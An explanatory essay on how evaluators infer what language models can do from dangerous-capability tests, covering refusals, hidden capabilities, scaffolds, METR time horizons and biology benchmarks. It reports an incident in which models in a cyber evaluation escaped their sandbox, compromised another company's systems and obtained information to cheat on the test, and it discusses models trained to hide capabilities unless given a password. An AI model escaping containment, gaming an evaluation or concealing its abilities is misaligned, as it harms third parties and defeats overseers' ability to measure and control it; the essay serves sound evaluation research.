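# Inferring competence from performance in dangerous-capability evaluations of language models

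## What these evaluations try to find out

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm or help a person to cause it. Companies that build large language models run these tests before releasing a new model, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own. Evaluators give the model tasks, record its output, and infer what it can do. The last step is the hardest, because an evaluator can read all of the output and still overestimate or underestimate the model's abilities.

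Most of this testing concerns biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, or autonomous operation. In biology and chemistry, evaluators worry that a model could supply expertise that a would-be weapon maker lacks. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of scientific knowledge and of the ability to design and troubleshoot experiments, along with private tests on workflows that map directly to harmful biological agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them. Cyber evaluators test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Tests of autonomous operation concern what a model could do over a long stretch of work without human direction, including whether it could escape its operators' control.

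The cyber hazard has developed fastest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts with evidence up to December 2025, contains no case of an AI system carrying out a real-world attack from start to finish by itself. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its own cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats the incident as an early example of dangerous ability and loss of control occurring together.

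Companies and governments base release decisions partly on the results of these tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. In these documents, developers describe how they will manage risk as their models improve. The frameworks often set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict a model. One framework excerpted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets its biological threshold at a model that enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon. Its developer plans to start with public question sets and then use tests closer to the real task. In the most ambitious of these, people would do realistic but safe laboratory work with and without a model.

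In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, even though their tests had not established that the models had this ability. Such inconclusive results are common.

### Models, refusals and kinds of test

A language model learns in two main stages. In pre-training, it learns general patterns and a great deal of information from an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further on selected examples and rewards outputs that people prefer, which turns a system that continues text into one that answers questions. During post-training, the developer also rewards the model for refusing certain requests. This changes how the model responds to those requests but may leave its ability to fulfil them intact.

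The ability of interest here is troubleshooting, which means naming the likely cause of a faulty result, and a check that would confirm it, when given the procedure and the result. A harmless example makes the kinds of test easier to compare. Biology students often measure how much protein a liquid contains by adding a dye that turns from brown to blue when it meets protein, with a deeper blue indicating more protein. Suppose a student finds that every tube turns blue, including the one with no protein. A likely cause is detergent left on badly rinsed glassware, which can also turn the dye blue. The student can check this by repeating the protein-free tube in thoroughly rinsed glass.

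The easiest way to test this is with a multiple-choice benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which the model picks from listed answers and is scored on the share it gets right. Here, "detergent residue" would be listed with a few wrong causes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) call this format closed-ended in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, and contrast it with open-ended tasks, where the model must produce its own answer. In an open-ended version, the model would read the student's notes and write a diagnosis for an expert to grade.

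An agent task also requires the model to act. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues describe an agent in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) as a language model plus a harness, which is the code around the model that builds its prompts, calls outside tools, keeps track of the state of the work and runs the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. For the dye problem, the evaluators might connect the model to a simulated laboratory, where it would have to choose which tubes to rerun, read the results and continue until the protein-free tube stayed brown.

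A model's refusal to answer questions on hazardous subjects can end any of these tests before it measures anything. Some developers therefore keep a helpful-only model for internal testing, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists access to model versions that testers can use without having to get around refusals as a best practice for rigorous evaluation.

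### Competence and performance

Evaluators of language models have to infer what a model can do from what it does, and linguists face much the same problem with speakers. Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of the language in concrete situations. Natural speech is full of false starts and broken rules, but these are weak evidence that the speaker has not mastered the grammar. Chomsky argued that performance would directly reflect competence only in an idealized speaker unaffected by memory limits, distraction and error. In real speakers, competence is only one of several influences on performance, so linguists have to infer it from imperfect speech.

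In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applies the distinction between performance and competence to machines, drawing on two cases from research on other minds. The first is about infants. Babies drop their favorite toys with no apparent thought for gravity, which could mean that they do not know unsupported things fall, or that they have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore showed infants puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in midair. The infants stared measurably longer at the floating object, as if surprised, so a test that did not depend on motor skill showed that they had the knowledge.

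The second case came out the other way. Chimpanzees raised near people do not learn to speak, and the fault might lie in their vocal tract. Researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky in a human household and taught him American Sign Language, which needs no vocal tract. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. The researchers had removed the suspected obstacle and the failure remained, which made it safer to conclude that the competence was missing. (Safer, not certain: there could always be another obstacle that nobody had thought of.)

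Performance can also exceed competence. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) compare a student who cheats and passes without knowing the material with one who knows it but fails out of anxiety. To avoid applying a human notion of knowledge to machines, they define performance as how closely a system's behavior matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. These definitions suit dangerous capabilities rather well, because a working attack does the same damage whether or not the model that wrote it understood anything. It is less clear how ideal the conditions may be, and philosophical accounts of ability differ on this.

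Both students have counterparts in the dye example. A model may pick "detergent residue" because that exact question, with its answer, was in its training data, and then miss the same fault when an evaluator describes it in other words. The presence of test material in training data is called contamination, and it resembles cheating but requires no intent. Conversely, a model may write a correct diagnosis in a full sentence and be marked wrong because the grading program expects a single letter. Millière and Rathkopf argue that models, though they do not get exam nerves, are subject to auxiliary factors, which lower performance without being part of the ability under test.

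They also observe that researchers apply the distinction unevenly to language models. People tend to question a good score (perhaps the model memorized the test) but accept a bad one at face value. That habit is a reasonable defense against hype, but it is the wrong bias in a test for dangerous abilities, where a bad score is the reassuring result.

### What each mistake costs

If an evaluator wrongly concludes that a model has a dangerous ability, the developer may needlessly withhold or restrict a useful product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, for example, that overly aggressive limits on cyber requests can hamper the people defending computer systems, who need many of the same skills as attackers.

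If an evaluator overlooks an ability that the model has (a miss), the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needed. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add restrictions later, but one that publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, cannot recall them, because anyone can download and run them.

This imbalance affects how much evidence is needed to justify going without safeguards. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the ability, *M* the loss from a miss and *F* the loss from a false alarm. Going without safeguards has an expected loss of *p* × *M*, and adding them has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Adding safeguards is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm (an invented figure), the cutoff is 1/51, or about 2 percent. Failure on a handful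 of tests is rarely enough evidence to put *p* that low.

The calculation assumes that safeguards work perfectly and that the harm from a missed ability and the burden of unnecessary safeguards can be measured on one scale, and nobody has good estimates of either. It also implies that if a miss is harmful enough, the developer should add every safeguard to every model and skip the evaluation. It therefore supports only the modest conclusion that absence of evidence for a dangerous ability is weak support for releasing a model without safeguards.

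*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds on what a model can do and adding a safety margin. This guards against overlooking capabilities because of weak prompting or poor tools, but not against inflated scores, since a score raised by contamination can't be treated as a lower bound.

### From output to risk

Evaluators who judge a model dangerous make three inferences: from its outputs to a score, from the score to its abilities, and from its abilities to the risk it poses. Each inference requires a separate assumption.

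Scoring an output assumes that the grade tracks success at the intended task. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes a test that would count quite different courses of events as success, so its score does not match the capability in question. A grader that searches for the word "detergent" would pass a model that listed twenty possible causes of the blue tubes and put detergent fourteenth. Carro and colleagues recommend separating the criterion (what makes an answer good) from the metric (the function that turns it into a number), because evaluators who confuse the two can no longer judge whether the metric is appropriate.

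Inferring ability from a score requires that the tasks fairly represent the ability and that nothing irrelevant raised or lowered the score. The first condition is especially hard to meet for dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that ethics or cost may rule out running the whole task, and that the thresholds themselves may be fairly abstract. Evaluators instead use parts of the task and substitutes for it. Success with the protein dye is evidence about troubleshooting in a hazardous procedure only if the skill carries over, which must be shown separately.

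Unusual factors unrelated to the ability being tested can affect a score. According to OpenAI's preliminary account of the July incident, which CSIS summarizes, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. A score obtained this way doesn't show whether the models could have solved the exercises honestly. But the break-in was strong evidence of cyber ability, which an evaluator who looked only at the score would have missed.

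Estimating risk from a model's abilities requires assumptions about who would use it, what they already have, and which barriers would remain. A CSIS primer describes a ladder whose rungs include expertise, money and materials. AI supplies some of the missing rungs, and at the top is a gate, the point at which some harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. In one study that the primer cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds differ from probabilities. If the baseline were 10 percent, a made-up figure, 4.7 times the odds would be about 34 percent.) A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed multistage lab work. The two results conflict only if writing a protocol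 and carrying it out are the same ability. The trial also doesn't show what effect newer models would have.

The same model ability can enable very different things depending on the user's expertise and equipment. CSIS reports that in August 2026 researchers used language models trained on genomes to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesized and tested nearly 300 of these and recovered 16 viable viruses. The work required expert researchers, specially fine-tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive screening. A novice with the same models would still lack nearly all the other requirements, which a well-equipped laboratory might already have.

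## Stating what the model would have to be able to do

The claim "The model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures" is too vague to test. Two evaluators could accept it and still disagree about how many faults the model has to diagnose, whether it may look things up, and whether a refusal counts as a failure. They might also be testing different systems, if one uses a public chatbot and the other runs the weights directly.

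The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) worked out what such a sentence has to specify. They borrow from a long debate about what it means for a person to be able to do something, but they don't assume that language models are agents. People also talk about what a particle detector can register without thinking that it wants anything.

### Queries and background conditions

Harding and Sharadin start with a *query*, which is one occasion for showing the ability, and a *success condition*, which determines what counts as success. For adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if its output matches their sum. For troubleshooting, a query could be one student's failed dye measurement, and the success condition could be that the model names the actual fault and a check that would confirm it. Accepting any plausible cause instead would test for a lesser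 ability.

The same query can be turned into different inputs, such as "What is 23 + 34?" and "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" Harding and Sharadin call a rule for turning queries into inputs a prompting strategy, and count it among the *background conditions* of the test. These also include the tools the model can call, the randomness in how it picks each word, and any instructions the operator inserts before the user's message. They compare the model to a man named Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin's background conditions include the lighting, how long he gets with each vase, and whether he may pick it up.

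### From a single trial to the orthodox analysis

The simplest procedure would be to run the model once, on one query under one fixed set of background conditions, and conclude that it has the ability if it succeeds and lacks it if it fails. Harding and Sharadin call this the naive protocol and criticize both inferences.

A model's success on one query might be luck. A program that ignores its input and picks every word at random has some chance of printing the right answer to any question, but nobody would credit it with the ability to answer. So an evaluator needs many queries, and the model has to succeed on enough of them.

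An auxiliary factor, such as dim light in Kevin's case, might have caused the failure. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt can raise a language model's score without changing the model.

Fixing both problems produces what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, which they take to be the working assumption of most people in machine learning:

A model can do a task if and only if there is a set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds on queries for that task.

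Under this definition, a model that fails in poor conditions can still count as capable, because success in one set of conditions is enough. But the definition is too broad. Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is the right answer but no evidence that it can add.

A defender of the orthodox analysis could reply that this prompt works only for sums that happen to equal 57, so the success isn't reliable. But a prompting strategy can be any rule that turns queries into inputs, including one that works out each sum in advance and tells the model to output it. With that rule, the model would succeed every time. Under the orthodox analysis, any model that can copy a number can therefore add, and any model that can copy a paragraph can troubleshoot. (Memorized answers cause similar trouble without anyone rigging the prompt.)

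### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin's solution is to add a condition that philosophers have applied to human abilities since the early twentieth century. In its simplest form, a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. Their version for models, which they call the conditional analysis of model abilities, runs roughly as follows:

A model can do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at the task across queries whenever the best explanation of that output is that the model was aiming at the task.

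They describe an output that meets the "if" part as one where the model *tries*, and add that nothing depends on whether it really deserves the word. What matters is whether this explanation predicts how the output would change if the input were different. They turn this into a behavioral test. Let *y* be the model's output for some input. The model is trying to do the task if and only if:

1. it produces an output other than *y* when someone changes the input in a way that is relevant to the task, and
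2. it still produces *y* when someone changes the input in a way that is irrelevant to the task.

A change to the prompt is relevant if it alters the query and irrelevant if it alters only the text around it. In the "output 57" case, changing 23 to 24 leaves the output at 57, so the model fails the first condition and isn't trying to add. Harding and Sharadin also consider a prompt that asks for a random number between 50 and 60, where the model happens to respond with 57. Replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" would probably change that output, so the model fails the second condition.

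An attempt can be incorrect. A model that answers 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34, and gives the same answers when the questions are reworded, is trying to add and getting it wrong. Failures of this kind are evidence that the model lacks the ability. Harding and Sharadin's protocol is to run many queries under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that weren't attempts, and measure how often the rest succeed. Evaluators should decide in advance what counts as an attempt, so that they aren't tempted to discard inconvenient failures.

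For the first condition, evaluators have to choose changes that alter the correct answer. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 alters the query but not the sum, so a perfect adder would fail the condition as written. The second condition is too strict for open-ended tasks, since a model that correctly identifies detergent as the cause may word its diagnosis differently each time. For these tasks, evaluators should compare the causes the model names and ignore the wording. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that for some tasks, such as translation, every change to the input may be relevant, which leaves no irrelevant changes for testing the second condition. They also expect that evaluators will sometimes have to look inside the model, because behavior can't distinguish two processes that produce the same outputs under all conditions.

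### Applying the test to a model that refuses

Suppose a model answers every question about a hazardous procedure with the same one-sentence refusal. The evaluator changes the fault in the question, then the procedure, and gets the same refusal. The model has failed the first condition, so its refusals aren't attempts, and the evaluator discards them. The naive protocol would have recorded each one as evidence of inability.

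Counting refusals as failures can make a large difference to the score. For example, if a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and answers 8 of the other 10 correctly, it succeeds on 8 percent of the questions but on 80 percent of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin think refusal training usually makes a model try less often but leaves it about as likely to succeed when it does try.

The 80 percent figure comes from only ten attempts, though, and the questions the model answered may have been the easy ones. Harding and Sharadin warn against ability claims based on a narrow range of attempts. If the model refuses all 100 questions, there are no attempts to score and the protocol can't give a result.

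Perfect refusal training, which would prevent a model from attempting a harmful task whatever the prompt, is also a problem for the definition. Harding and Sharadin would want to say that such training had removed the ability. But it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case their analysis implies that it has the ability. Philosophers associate this old objection to conditional analyses with Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm. For example, someone with a severe phobia of snakes might be physically capable of picking one up if she tried, yet be unable to bring herself to try.

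Harding and Sharadin suggest borrowing an amendment from Mandelkern and colleagues, under which a person can do something if there is some action available to her such that, if she tried *that*, she would do the thing in question. For a text-only model, they suggest, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that the amendment doesn't escape the objection. Evaluators can work without settling this, because Harding and Sharadin describe perfect refusal training as hypothetical, and a helpful-only model can supply the missing attempts. (Strictly speaking, a helpful-only model is a different model.)

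A more practical weakness is that the behavioral test catches a flat refusal but not a convincing bad answer. If a model consistently gives mediocre diagnoses that vary with the fault and stay much the same when the question is reworded, it meets both conditions. The evaluator then records genuine failures, even though the model might do much better with a different prompt.

### Exhibited, possessed and hidden capabilities

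Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, needed definitions that covered this case, because they had deliberately trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. They use three terms:

- A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task.
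- It *possesses* a capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, which means a prompt that doesn't itself effectively provide the capability.
- A capability that the model possesses is *hidden* from a developer or auditor who doesn't know which prompts bring it out.

A capability can therefore be hidden from an outside auditor but familiar to the developer. The definition of possession is close to the orthodox analysis, with the word "reasonable" serving the function that Harding and Sharadin assign to trying. This definition also makes it hard to prove that a model lacks a capability. As Greenblatt and colleagues point out, the model may fail with every prompt the evaluators think of but succeed with one they missed.

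In their example of an unreasonable prompt, the task is to translate single words from French to English. The prompt can tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. The behavioral test can help explain why. Suppose an evaluator swaps the dictionary entry for a French word with another entry and asks for the same word again. A model that was translating from its own knowledge should give the same answer as before. If its answer follows the altered entry, it was probably looking the word up. But it might also know French and be deferring to the user's dictionary, so the evaluator should also run the test without the dictionary.

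For the student's blue tubes, an instruction to consider several causes before answering adds no information about dyes, while "detergent can turn this dye blue" gives away the answer. Many prompts are harder to classify. If the evaluator attached the manufacturer's manual, which might list twenty common faults, the model would still have to match one of them to the student's notes and think of a check. Worked examples are also ambiguous. Harding and Sharadin suggest that they serve partly to get the model to attempt this task rather than another, but an example with the same fault would supply the diagnosis.

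There is probably no sharp line between what the model contributes and what the prompt contributes, but an evaluator can ask who would be able to write the prompt. If writing it takes the very expertise being tested, the model's success is mostly evidence of the prompt writer's expertise. If the prompt only attaches a manual that anyone can download, a malicious user could do the same, so what the model achieves with the manual matters regardless of how credit is divided between them. Any claim about the model's ability should then mention the manual.

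The definition of possession covers only capabilities that prompts can elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues note that it includes what someone could exploit through a developer's interface, but excludes capabilities that a little fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) would easily bring out. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, so the evaluator must also decide which system the claim is about.

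### Which system the claim is about

Harding and Sharadin define a model as its weights and architecture. They treat everything else as background conditions, even the code that splits text into pieces the model can process. They consider this choice largely a convention, and suggest that any feature that stays the same in every evaluation can reasonably count as part of the model. They also think it makes sense to speak of a new model when a scaffold becomes complex enough.

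Whether a system counts as having a dangerous capability can depend on where we draw the system's boundary. If a content filter blocks every harmful output before the user sees it, the service as a whole can't produce the harmful output, but the model inside it still can. Philosophers say that the filter *masks* the model's ability, much as thick bubble wrap around a vase stops a person from breaking it without removing their ability to break vases.

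A developer that plans to publish a model's weights needs to know what the model can do without the filter and with whatever scaffolds and fine-tuning outsiders could manage, since people who download the weights won't have to install the filter. A developer that offers the model only through its own service also needs to test that service with the filters it will run, because filters sometimes fail. A reassuring result for the service doesn't show that the weights would be safe to publish.

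Carro and colleagues provide a useful checklist for reporting the choice. Their "identity conditions" cover the system's name and version, its architecture and parameters where possible, and whether it is a fine-tuned variant. Their "operational context" covers how the evaluators accessed the system, its settings, tools, and token or query limits, and the hardware where applicable.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, has published some evidence on how much the scaffold matters. It estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes human experts when the model should succeed at it half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes METR's move from one set of testing software, Vivaria, to another, Inspect. To check the effect of the move, METR compared five models on the same tasks under both. From Vivaria to Inspect, the estimate fell from 9.2 minutes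 to 6.0 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 94 minutes to 78 for OpenAI's o3, but rose from 122 minutes to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These estimates have wide margins of error, but when METR compared scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. The effect was modest and nearly disappeared when METR ran three models on a larger set of tasks. Changing the tasks had a larger effect. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR revised both tasks and software, and METR attributes such changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

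Harding and Sharadin recommend looking for the conditions under which each model does best. They don't think giving every model the same scaffold and prompts is fairest, because conditions that suit one model may hold another back. METR similarly chooses a scaffold for each model using a small set of practice tasks before running the main test, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

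### How reliable the model has to be

All of these definitions require the model to succeed reliably, and the evaluator has to decide how often that is. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, show how much depends on the decision. METR's announcement from December 2025, which a LessWrong thread titled *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reproduces, gave two horizons on METR's original set of tasks:

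| Required success rate | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80 percent | 27 minutes |

Both figures come from the same runs. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, gives the longer one and uses "some" in place of the success rate.

METR gets these numbers by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. If *t* is the time a human expert needs and *h* is the 50 percent horizon, the curve has the form

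*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half. For the probability to be 80 percent, (*t*/*h*)^*k* must equal 1/4, and METR's two figures then imply a *k* of about 0.58. This is a rather flat curve. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a steeper one, with horizons of 173 minutes at 50 percent and 32 minutes at 80 percent on the same original tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 was therefore the more capable model at the lower standard and slightly the less capable one at the higher standard.

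The estimates were also uncertain. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR said it did not believe the top of that range, which it attributed to a shortage of long tasks. It later revised the tasks and corrected an error in its calculations. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reads the values from METR's data file as of October 2026, gives the same model about 4.9 hours at 50 percent, almost unchanged, and 49 minutes at 80 percent, nearly double the earlier estimate.

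A fitted curve can also hide differences between kinds of task. A commenter in the LessWrong thread pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours, which were mostly about cybersecurity, and about half of those lasting four to sixteen hours. The overall figure would mislead someone who wanted to know how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. Real work may differ from all of these tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that models there can handle only far shorter tasks than benchmark results suggest.

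Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph based on 50 percent success doesn't measure reliable performance at all. His objection is fair for anyone who wants to use a model's work without checking it. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the December curve to 99 percent gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but this figure is better evidence of the curve's limits than of the model's.

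A 50 percent success rate may be too high a bar for dangerous capabilities. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, a single success under any conditions may be cause for concern. An attacker who can try again doesn't need a reliable tool. If each attempt at an exploit independently has a 5 percent chance of working (an invented figure), 50 attempts have about a 92 percent chance of producing at least one success.

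However, the attempts may not be independent. A 50 percent success rate could mean the model succeeds on half its attempts at every task, or that it always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the other half. METR says the truth is somewhere in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed tasks. Evaluators should therefore run each task several times (METR uses six runs) and report how the successes are distributed across tasks as well as the average.

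An attacker has to be able to recognize a successful output. A program that picks words at random could in principle print a working exploit, but nobody could find it among the nonsense. An attacker can often test code by running it, so even a low success rate may be dangerous. With a flawed laboratory protocol, weeks of work may pass before anyone notices the flaw. The required success rate should reflect how many attempts a user could make and how easily the user could check them.

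### A full ability claim

The claim that a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures might become the following, in which the model and all of the numbers are invented:

> Model X, version 2, in its helpful-only form and without content filters, can diagnose faulty protein measurements when it has a calculator and the dye manufacturer's manual but no internet access. Given a student's procedure and results, with one fault that the evaluators introduced, it names that fault as the most likely cause and proposes a check that would confirm it. It does this in at least 80 percent of cases that were not in its training data, with one attempt per case and at most 20,000 tokens of output. The prompt doesn't name the fault or include a worked example that features it.

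A wrong diagnosis counts against this claim but a refusal doesn't, so the evaluators have to report how many cases the model refused and add cases if few attempts remain. If they cared about a user who could test ten suggestions, they would replace the 80 percent requirement with a requirement that at least one of ten attempts succeed. Testing the public chatbot would require a separate claim that lists the chatbot's own filters and settings instead of these.

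## Choosing tasks that test doing as well as knowing

A student may know that detergent turns the dye in a protein assay blue, yet spend an afternoon blaming the dye when all of his tubes turn blue because he doesn't think of detergent. Language models can also fail to use what they know, so evaluators who want to support a claim about troubleshooting need tasks that require a model to apply its knowledge.

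### Knowing that and knowing how

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is the case from knowing *how* to do something. He argued that know-how can't consist of looking up facts and applying them. If acting intelligently always required thinking of the right rule first, then choosing that rule intelligently would require thinking of another rule, and so on without end.

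Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in "Knowing How" (2001) that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. Someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a certain way of riding is a way for her to ride, and she knows this in a practical way that she may not get from reading a description. They also separate know-how from ability. A ski instructor may know how to do a stunt that she can't perform herself.

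It is hard to say what counts as doing a task for a system that outputs only text and tool calls. In computing, a model can carry out a task by writing commands if the software around it runs them without further human action. In a laboratory, a person or a robot still has to carry out whatever the model writes, so the model can at best act as an instructor. A test of a language model alone therefore can't show that it can use a pipette, but it can show whether the model picks out the facts that matter in a particular case, puts the steps in a workable order and recovers when one of them fails.

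*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) recommends measuring five abilities separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. A single "biology" score would blend them. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates tests of what a model knows from tests of how useful it is on research tasks. Some of the tests it counts as applied consist of multiple-choice questions, so a test's format doesn't determine which kind it is.

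### Recognizing the right answer

The easiest thing to test is whether the model has the information at all. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions to test this: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A public set of questions about how to build a weapon would help people build one, so the question writers avoided asking for hazardous knowledge directly. They started from accounts of how an attacker might proceed, then asked about knowledge that precedes the hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question.

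Li and colleagues tested whether their public questions were a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge by giving two models 122 biology questions they had removed from the set as too sensitive to publish. Each model scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers used unlearning to strip out the knowledge. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track more dangerous knowledge, at least in those two models. But the private questions were multiple choice too, so the results don't show whether either model could do anything with the knowledge.

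Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. They add that a model with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

High scores on WMDP are now normal. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, four openly available models scored between 78.1 and 86.4 percent on the biology questions and between 64.6 and 76.5 percent on chemistry, where guessing would give 25 percent. The top two biology scores, 86.4 and 86.3, each had a margin of error of nearly two points. Even Zephyr-7B, a small model that Li and colleagues tested in 2024, got 65.5 percent. WMDP can still help to clear a weak model, but it shows little about a strong one except that the information is probably there.

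Passing a multiple-choice test doesn't show whether the model would have thought of the answers by itself. Picking "detergent residue" from a list of four causes is easier than coming up with it, and the student in the example might have been able to pick it from the list. Each question also requires only one piece of knowledge.

### Writing an answer without a list

Open-ended questions give the model no list of answers to choose from. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes results on one such test, World-Class Biology, which has 96 questions based on 46 research scenarios. The model reads about experimental findings and writes its own interpretation. A grader then compares the answer with an expert's explanation and with a rubric that lists what a correct answer must contain and which scientific errors would invalidate it.

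SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that develops many of these tests, reports that the PhD-level biologists it tested averaged below 14 percent on these questions. Reflection AI's own model, Beam, scored 37.9 percent, and the best of the 13 models in the comparison, Kimi K3, scored 47.9 percent.

A model that does well on this test can apply relevant facts to an unfamiliar case without being given a list of them, which takes more than recall. Grading requires deciding whether two differently worded explanations mean the same thing. Reflection AI had three other language models decide by majority vote, which is quick and repeatable, but the three could make the same mistakes. The test also ends after one answer, so it doesn't measure whether a model can rethink a misread result, as a real researcher usually has to when the next experiment fails.

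### Questions about what goes wrong at the bench

Much of what an experienced laboratory scientist knows is *tacit*, meaning she learned it by practice and has seldom written it down. If most people can't carry out dangerous work because they lack this knowledge, evaluators should test for it directly. The best-known attempt is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Virologists wrote its questions about practical laboratory methods and failed experiments, and left out explicitly hazardous material.

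Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct one and no incorrect one, which makes the questions much harder to pass than ordinary multiple choice. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, of which 107 need no images. Reflection AI reports that human experts scored 21.1 percent on those 107. GLM-5.2 led the models with 56.4 percent, followed by Inkling 1T with 55.5 percent, and Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied at about 52 percent. All 13 models in this comparison have publicly available weights, so it includes no current scores for closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

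Chan and colleagues report that, on an earlier version of the test, the leading model scored 43.8 percent and virologists scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own areas of expertise. The 56.4 percent score comes from a different version, so the increase from 43.8 percent doesn't measure progress.

Experts get four out of five questions wrong in their own field partly because a question counts as right only if they judge every statement in it correctly. If every question had six statements and a test-taker judged each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others (both are simplifications), the chance of getting the whole question right would be *q*⁶. An expert score of 21.1 percent would then correspond to a *q* of about 77 percent, and a model's score of 52 percent to a *q* of about 90 percent. The model is still clearly ahead, but "twice as good as the experts" would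 be a poor description of the gap.

A written test of tacit knowledge can cover only the part of bench experience that somebody has managed to articulate, because know-how is no longer tacit once a question writer has put it into a statement that a program can mark. High scores suggest that this part is larger than people had assumed, and Chan and colleagues cite one analysis arguing that the tacit-knowledge barrier has been overstated. They also caution that a benchmark score doesn't establish that anyone could complete an experiment from start to finish.

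Whoever writes a VCT question has also done some of the user's work by picking out the details that matter and writing them down. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know to mention the color of the liquid. In the dye example, the student might report only that his protein measurements "came out too high," and a model would have to ask to find out that the protein-free tube turned blue.

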